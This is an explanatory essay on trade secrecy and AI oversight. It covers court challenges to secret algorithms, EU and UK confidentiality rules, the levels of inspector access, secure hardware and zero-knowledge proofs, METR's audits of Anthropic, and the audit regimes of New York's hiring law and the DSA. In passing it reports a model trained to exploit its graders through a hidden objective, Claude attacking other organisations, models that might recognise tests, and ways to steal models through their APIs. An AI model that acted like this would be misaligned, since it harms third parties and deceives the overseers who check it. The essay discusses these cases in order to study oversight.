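Houston's school district scored teachers on how much their pupils' test results had improved and could dismiss those with low scores. A company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its code as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce a score from the information available. It also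 admitted that it would not promptly correct an error, because that meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could change every other teacher's score.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm and cannot offer a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secret intact. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

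In Wisconsin the score was one consideration among several, and the court ruled that it could not determine the sentence, while in Houston a teacher could lose the job over a low score. Even allowing for this difference, the Houston approach seems better, because it makes the user of a secret system bear the consequences of the secrecy. A company may keep its method secret, but a public body that cannot explain its decisions may have to stop using the system. However, constitutional due process binds only the state, so someone applying to a private lender could not invoke it.

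Criminal defendants who ask for source code usually lose. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which a party contested access to the code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA traces, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In *Chubbs* (2015), a California court held that published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. A New Jersey court granted access in *Pickett* (2021), noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies.

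An earlier discovery about a similar program, FST, helped persuade the New Jersey court. Experts who had read FST's code under a court order found that it left out some weakly informative genetic locations. Nobody could have learned this from the documentation, and later work showed that the omission made the program overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without that earlier disclosure, the New Jersey defendant would have had much less evidence that reading the code mattered. Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because a party needs access to obtain the evidence that would justify access.

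### Does Article 78 invite delay?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci doubts that an authority enforcing the AI Act is in a stronger position than these defendants, though it should be. Gauci blames Article 78, the Act's confidentiality provision. Authorities may request only what is "strictly necessary", a term the Act does not define, while a company can assert secrecy with little evidence. The Act has no procedure for settling the dispute, so an authority may have to litigate before it sees the documents. Meanwhile the company can redact or withhold them, and even a weak claim gains it time.

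Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. It governs what they do with information after a company hands it over, and gives the company no right to refuse. Margoni and King describe this confidentiality as "reactive". Other provisions, such as Articles 74 and 91, require companies to hand over records, and they contain no exception for trade secrets.

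Gauci also quotes Article 78 as providing that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the Act as adopted in 2024 does not override confidentiality so clearly. It lists its own "effective implementation", in particular for inspections, investigations and audits, among the interests that authorities must protect when they handle confidential information. An authority could cite this clause to justify using a secret file in an investigation, or equally to keep the investigation itself confidential.

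The "strictly necessary" limit is more useful to a company that wants to stall, because it restricts what authorities may request and so lets a provider dispute the scope of each demand. The same paragraph requires authorities to secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it, but it sets no deadline for resolving such disputes.

Penalties make withholding information risky. Gauci mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, but those apply to prohibited practices such as social scoring. A company that gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of at most €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher. For general-purpose models, a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent for giving such information, failing to answer a formal request or refusing access for an evaluation.

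The lower of the two figures applies to smaller companies, which weakens the threat. Suppose the lender's supplier has an annual turnover of €40 million. It could be fined at most €400,000 for an incomplete answer, but up to €1.2 million for breaching the main duties for high-risk systems. If the missing pages would prove such a breach, the supplier might be better off withholding them and hoping that nobody notices.

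Gauci is therefore wrong to treat Article 78 as an obstacle authorities must clear before they can see anything, but right to worry about delay. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information even after losing before an authority and a court. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to substantiate a secrecy claim, after which the authority would automatically see the material in a secure setting. This seems the most useful of the suggested reforms, because companies would no longer benefit from stalling and genuine secrets would stay protected.

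Margoni and King would reach a similar result by interpreting the existing law. Under their proposal, companies would file a declaration for each claimed secret, and the AI Office or a national authority would rule on it in a reasoned decision that the company could appeal. They rely on *Antea Polska* (2022), a public procurement case in which the CJEU held that authorities may not simply accept a bidder's claim to secrecy. Extending that rule to AI is plausible, though they warn that authorities may lack the staff to review so many claims.

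### Private review and confidentiality rings

Courts can already use secret evidence without publishing it. The simplest way is private (*in camera*) review, in which the judge reads the document without showing it to the other side. This works well for deciding whether a document is relevant or deserves protection at all, but badly for technical disputes, because the judge may not understand the model and hears only the company's experts.

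A confidentiality ring addresses this by limiting access to a few named people, usually outside lawyers and independent experts, who promise to use the material only in that case. In trade secrets litigation, the EU Directive allows such rings but requires them to include at least one person from each side as well as the lawyers. Gauci notes that in *RegioJet* (C-57/21), a competition case, the CJEU accepted that national courts may use them even where a directive does not expressly provide for them. US judges do the same through protective orders, some of which limit material to "attorneys' eyes only".

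Under this arrangement, lawyers may know why a claim will fail and be unable to tell their client, and few applicants can pay an expert to study a credit model. Access may also be too narrow. The teachers' expert in Houston saw far more of the underlying code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

Sometimes another kind of access is enough. In *Antea Polska*, the CJEU required authorities to share the essential content of a protected document in neutral form as far as possible, for example as a summary. Cen and colleagues argue that someone without access to a model's internals may learn as much by sending it many queries, given enough computing power and the user logs. They propose that courts consider what the legal claim requires, whether the request is proportionate and whether a reasonable alternative exists. If the lender's applicant sued for discrimination,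 for instance, her statistician could run thousands of altered applications through the model and read the test reports inside a confidentiality ring, while the software company kept the weights.

### Secrets that regulators keep

Confidentiality encourages companies to be candid with an authority, but it can hide how the authority does its job. In January 2025 David Babbs of Clean Up the Internet, a British campaign group, asked the communications regulator Ofcom about its meetings with Meta, X, Google and TikTok. He wanted to know whether the companies had influenced Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content. Ofcom released some documents and confirmed that it had met Meta and TikTok, but gave no details. It refused to confirm or deny that it held information about meetings with X or Google.

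Ofcom relied on section 393 of the Communications Act 2003. While a business is still operating, this section forbids disclosing information about it that Ofcom obtained "in exercise of a power", unless the business consents or one of several exceptions applies. Officials who break the rule can go to prison for up to two years. Ofcom argued that the section encourages companies to be frank by assuring them that nothing they tell the regulator will be disclosed. It also argued that the rule would be unworkable if it treated volunteered information differently from compelled information.

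In *David Babbs v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal upheld the refusal in March and accepted that this distinction could make the rule unworkable. It held that the ban covers more than commercially sensitive material, including the dates, agendas and attendees of meetings. It agreed that openness about online safety is in the public interest, but this made no difference because the exemption is absolute.

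This is far broader than trade secrecy, which requires a company to show that the information is valuable because it is secret. The date of a meeting would rarely qualify. Lu (2026), in *Freedom of Information Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 must go*, calls the decision defensible as a reading of the text but "deeply troubling". Clean Up the Internet reports that Ofcom also refused to disclose whether any company it had fined under the Online Safety Act had paid, although this would reveal nothing about how a product works. The group has won the right to appeal, according to Good Law Project's *Social media* (2026).

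Ofcom's power to collect information is strong by comparison. It can compel platforms to answer its formal demands, and in October 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to those demands by three internet companies (Administrative Court Blog, *Information notices under the Online Safety Act*, 2026). The public, however, cannot find out when Ofcom met the platforms.

The US administration has gone further and withheld the rules themselves. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release, but it would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records with some exemptions, and sued on 1 September. The government soon produced 132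 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement in September that The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* mentions. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details from the government's letter and index. The office withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and gave different reasons for different records:

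| Records | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A seven-page draft executive order | The same privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential commercial information, because the names come from the companies' customer lists |

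The commercial ground is plausible for the messages, since a customer list is a classic trade secret. It cannot explain why the government withheld its own framework, and the office did not claim that it could. The privilege for deliberation normally protects drafts and advice, so it fits the draft order better than a finished policy. The national security ground is harder for an outsider to judge. Describing the tests might help attackers, or help companies prepare for the tests, but that would hardly justify hiding which models the framework covers or what companies agree to do. Until the government releases at least that much, outsiders cannot check whether companies follow the framework or whether officials apply it evenly.

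## How deep inspectors look and how secrets are protected

Once inspectors get past a company's claim of secrecy, they and the company still have to agree on how much of the system to examine and how to keep the information from leaking. Published documents expose no secrets, but inspectors can prove little from them. With a copy of the model's weights, inspectors could answer questions they couldn't answer any other way, but the copy would be a valuable target for theft.

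### What each depth of access reveals

| Access | What an inspector can conclude | What the inspector takes on trust | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Whether the company published what the law requires, and whether its claims fit together | Nearly everything else, including tests it never mentioned | Nothing new |
| Black-box queries | That a fault exists, and roughly how common it is in the cases tested | That customers get the same model | Enough answers to imitate the model |
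| Richer outputs, such as exact probabilities | How close the model comes to failing | That the company has not altered the extra outputs | Parts of the model's internals, or all of a simple model |
| White-box access | What the model can do without its safeguards, and sometimes why it behaves as it does | That these are the weights in use | The model itself |
| Organisational evidence, such as interviews, decision logs and compute records | What the company knew, who approved a release, and what it runs internally | That the records are complete and the staff candid | Research plans, methods and computing budgets |

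Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. These sources rarely reveal the exact test conditions or whether the company softened bad results. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, it considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. The public statement was defensible, but outsiders couldn't have known how uncertain Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

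Black-box queries give an inspector evidence that the company did not write. They can prove that a fault exists, but they can only put an upper limit on how common an undiscovered fault might be. If a system fails on a share p of queries, the chance of seeing no failure in n random queries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. An inspector who sends 3,000 queries and sees no failure can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A chatbot that answers ten million similar queries a day could still fail on nearly 10,000 of them. The calculation assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the company doesn't recognise them and treat them differently.

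METR (2026) used this kind of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through a programming interface, and METR tested the model on five tasks. One question was whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Test tasks can show that a model is good at research problems, but how much time it saves the company's researchers also depends on how they work. METR did not try to assess the model for particular alignment properties, which concern whether it behaves as its developers intend.

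Inspectors who see a model's output probabilities as well as its text can detect rare failures that a few ordinary queries would probably miss. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, but its output probabilities imply a 1 per cent chance of complying. A user who asks 100 times then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting it to comply at least once.

The same detail makes a model easier to copy. Suppose the hypothetical lender's model multiplies 20 inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. An inspector who sees only approvals and refusals needs many queries to work out the weights. If the inspector sees the exact probability, each query gives one equation with 21 unknowns (the 20 weights and the constant), so 21 well-chosen applications reveal the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues carried out this attack on commercial services in *Stealing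 Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Large language models are harder to copy completely this way, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

An inspector with white-box access can retrain a model to stop refusing requests, as a thief might, and then measure what it can do. The inspector can also look for the causes of a behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that graded its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send queries and failed. Because only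 one team was limited to queries, the result is suggestive at best, and the training data may have helped the other teams as much as the weights did. That would be fairly good news for the lender's supervisor, which can demand the training data more easily than the weights.

An inspector needs organisational evidence to establish whether managers ignored a warning, because even perfect knowledge of the weights would not show it. The inspector can collect this evidence without examining the model. The main weakness is that the company itself may not have a complete set of records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three attacks by Claude on other organisations after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that its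 search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. If METR had received only the original set, it would have had no obvious way to tell that something was missing.

White-box access and organisational evidence also carry different risks. To steal a model's weights, someone has to copy a large file, which is fairly easy to guard. But an inspector who sees organisational evidence may learn, for example, that a company has doubled its spending on one kind of training, and server security can't stop them from remembering it.

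### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can see very different evidence and both report finding no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make this difference visible. The levels range from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. They cover "frontier" AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

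AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor mostly studies a particular system, with some non-public information, and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor therefore has to assume that the company's information is accurate and leaves out nothing important.

AAL-2 requires the auditor to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. The auditor also considers risks across the company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Depending on the audit's purpose, the auditor might interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, governance records and records of how the company allocates computing power. The auditor can check these sources against one another but still has to assume that the company is not coordinating a deception across them.

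At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Only AAL-4 audits can rule out deception large enough to change the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI. It matches the best current practice, so a company could commission such an audit without waiting for new methods. They want AAL-2 soon for the leading companies, because an audit of one released system can miss much of the risk. A company might cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or poor security might let thieves steal a well-tested model.

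Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. For AAL-4, an auditor would have to establish that the company had disclosed every relevant model and computing cluster, that nobody had edited the logs, and that the tested model was the one in use. That would be hard at a company with many data centres and a steady stream of experimental models. They call for research on the missing tools and for early trials at the leading companies. After reviewing an Anthropic report in October 2025, METR acknowledged that its own practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

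### Looking without taking a copy

The simplest protection is to leave sensitive files with the company and bring the inspector to them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If the inspectors take no copies, a security breach at their own office exposes less. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

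The main burden of on-site inspection is time. METR's main assessment of Anthropic in 2026 took about 28 person-weeks (the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A nondisclosure agreement lets a company penalize an inspector who leaks a secret, but the inspector still knows it, so these agreements work best when few people know the secret. They also leave the public to trust the inspector's account. If inspectors use the company's computers, the company may be able to see which files they open, unless it has to turn off such logging, which the EU can require.

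Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive for the auditor to see. Somebody then has to check that system. If the company supplies it, the auditor is mostly trusting the company's software instead of its documents.

### Secure hardware

A company that owns a valuable model may not want to send it to an auditor, while the auditor may not want to send the company its test questions, since the company could train the model to answer them. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip, offers a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's material:

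1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, run the test and release only the final scores.
2. The chip loads the program into encrypted memory and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies exactly which program is running.
3. Both sides check the attestation, then send the encrypted weights and the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the protected area and releases the scores, along with a fingerprint of the weights it used.

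Protecting secrets can require little extra computing. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips added less than 7 per cent to the running time of most language-model queries. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model.

This protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys that the protection depends on, by putting a device between a server's processor and its memory. The risk is greater in an audit, because the company under inspection may own the machine and have engineers who could tamper with it, whereas cloud customers may reasonably assume that nobody will do this in a guarded data centre.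 Using a neutral data centre or a sealed machine would reduce the risk.

Even if the chip is sound, the auditor can use it to confirm only that a known program ran on a particular set of weights. The auditor still needs evidence that customers receive the same model. One way to get it is to require the live service to run in protected hardware too and to compare the fingerprints. This is more disruptive than setting up a single test machine.

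### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. It relies on mathematics rather than on the chip. In the lender's case, the software company would first publish a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The regulator would then send the company 10,000 test applications. The company would run them through the model and return the decisions with a proof that the committed weights produced them. The regulator could check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check would fail if the company had used a fairer model for the test.

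The company could even keep the individual decisions secret and prove only that the approval rates of two groups differ by less than, say, five percentage points. The proof would take longer to compute, but outsiders would learn almost nothing that helps them copy the model.

For large models, the main obstacle is the time it takes to produce proofs. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a single machine would take more than three months to prove 10,000 runs. Proving how a company trained a model is even harder. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with only 10 million weights, and real training runs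 can need many thousands of steps. Newer methods may well be faster. Proofs are much easier to produce for a small credit model, so the lender's supervisor could probably use them long before an inspector of frontier models could.

A valid proof can still mislead. If the 10,000 test applications include few people with irregular incomes, the proof will reveal little about how the model treats them. The regulator also has to choose the right measure of fairness, which a proof can't do. And the company could use the committed model for the test and another for its customers, unless it also has to prove that the committed model made some of its live decisions. The supervisor could pick those decisions at random from the lender's records after they are made.

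### Redacted reports

Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs don't help much with interviews and internal plans. For these, an auditor usually writes a full report and publishes a version with the secrets removed. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

Redaction takes very little effort, but a redacted report's usefulness to readers depends on who chooses the cuts and how precisely the auditor may describe them. An auditor might write that the report omits the number of chips used for one training run, and that the conclusion would stand without it. Readers then know what is missing and can consider whether it matters. If the auditor writes only that confidential material supports the conclusion, readers have to trust the auditor's judgement.

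### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's conclusions in its reviews of Anthropic changed with the access it was given. The reviews mostly concern misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, and the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety work can't keep pace.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and received a version with five passages that the public did not get. In May it reviewed the part of an earlier risk report that dealt with automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this earlier report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out, but it evidently needed less access to criticise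 the report's argument than it would have needed to confirm it. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

METR published its next review, which covered part of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their only evidence was the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were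 not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. However, Anthropic had already left some examples out of the public version of its own report, and those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could share this conclusion with readers but not the examples behind it. A review can therefore be published without redactions and still rest on evidence that readers can't see.

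By then Anthropic had announced much wider access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, explains that the company could not publish all its safety information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Under these terms Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It kept the power to require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

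### The November assessment

METR published its most detailed work on 5 November, after examining Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied data on headcount and AI use. They also saw metrics from different stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of this is organisational evidence, which no amount of querying Claude would have revealed.

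METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

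A companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered the models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, which it could not have done from the public report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", the wording Anthropic used in August.

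### What readers can check

Most of METR's strongest evidence is missing from the public report because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping rivals. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration. That finding has large consequences for any forecast, but readers can't examine the reasoning behind it.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Every redaction that mattered to its conclusions is listed there or described elsewhere in the report, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. They can also dispute how METR treated the index, but they have to accept Anthropic's scores for models that nobody outside can test. Since the alternative analyses range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, the public evidence alone cannot justify much confidence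 in a figure of two.

Mowshowitz infers that the published argument is only the part METR was allowed to show and that the hidden case is stronger. That may be true, but much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to METR and Anthropic. Readers can't see the evidence behind a difficult judgement that another careful evaluator might have made differently.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had raised a similar worry in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that society cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This weakens the comparison with financial audits. An investor can understand an accountant's short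 opinion without seeing the ledgers because accountants follow known rules. METR had to devise much of its method as it went along, so its readers have more need to see the evidence.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still a serious one. If the evidence would help rivals speed up their research, publishing it could add to the risk that METR was investigating. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage, and outsiders cannot tell which concern led to a particular redaction. The subject of a review probably also affects what gets redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape control. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies have some interest in helping each other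 avoid that danger, whereas the November assessment examined how one of them gets ahead.

Authorities could receive a full version of a report without the evidence being made public, but none is known to have received the full version of METR's report. On 27 November the chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the report and asked the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

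A second evaluator could check METR's work without wider disclosure of company secrets. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with more. If one of them read the full report and the same internal data, it could state publicly whether it reached the same conclusions as METR.

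## Who conducts independent audits, who pays and what the audits have found

Most auditors depend on fees from the companies they examine, though METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic. The value of an audit depends partly on who chose the auditor and who can keep the results from the public.

| Audit | Who chooses the scope | Who sees the result | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|
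| Company hires the auditor voluntarily | The company, by contract | The company and anyone it decides to tell | The company |
| Company hires the auditor because a law requires it | The law in outline, the company and auditor in detail | The company, usually the regulator, and the public if the law says so | The company, by redacting the report or ignoring the law |
| Regulator audits the company | The regulator, within its powers | The regulator and usually the company | The regulator, which may owe the company confidentiality |
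| Researchers or journalists audit uninvited | The researchers | Anyone, once they publish | Nobody directly, but the company can cut off access or threaten to sue |

In the hypothetical lender's case, the software company could commission an audit of its loan model's error rates and withhold the report if it disliked the result. A banking supervisor could examine approval rates, but applicants might never learn what it found. A newspaper could submit made-up applications and publish the decisions, but it would not see the training data.

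Companies have the least control over what uninvited auditors publish, but they can cut off these auditors' access most easily. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said the researchers had collected data without permission. They could still publish, but they lost access to the company's archive of political ads.

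### New York's law on hiring tools

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. Each year they must hire an independent auditor, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Employers must publish this "impact ratio", but the law sets no minimum for it, such as the 0.8 used in the four-fifths rule.

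Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors, including human judgement, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

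That is about 5 per cent, but nobody can say what share of employers broke the law, because outsiders don't know which employers use a tool that it covers. The paper's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

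Employers have good reason to hide a bad audit result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios, though they could not find out why.

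Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Some auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break this rule. If they are right, employers probably published mainly the favourable audits.

### What the posted audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 published in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with nine out of 386, because an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53 per cent.

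The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically significant result. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. Random scores will usually make the groups look similar whatever the tool does. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

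Missing information is a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool advanced all 50 women instead, the ratio would be about 1.27.

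Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent, which is still high enough to make a clean result doubtful.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection should have caught some of these problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department examined 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same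 audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

The department relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

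### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Critics had often questioned whether platforms published complete data about themselves, and *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) traces the demand for outside verification to this problem.

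Under Article 37, each company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year. Google (2025) explains in its response to its audit that the platform pays, and that the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. The auditor must recommend improvements for any opinion other than "positive". The company then publishes its response and the audit report, but may redact sensitive information from the report.

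Most of the companies run social networks, online shops or search engines, but the law now covers chatbots too. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), so OpenAI will also have to commission these audits.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it has an interest in the system's reputation. Of the auditors' opinions on individual obligations, 11 per cent were negative in 2024 and 6 per cent in 2025. Yet 19 of the 23 services in the second round got a negative opinion overall, because negative opinions on a few obligations can be enough for a platform to fail.

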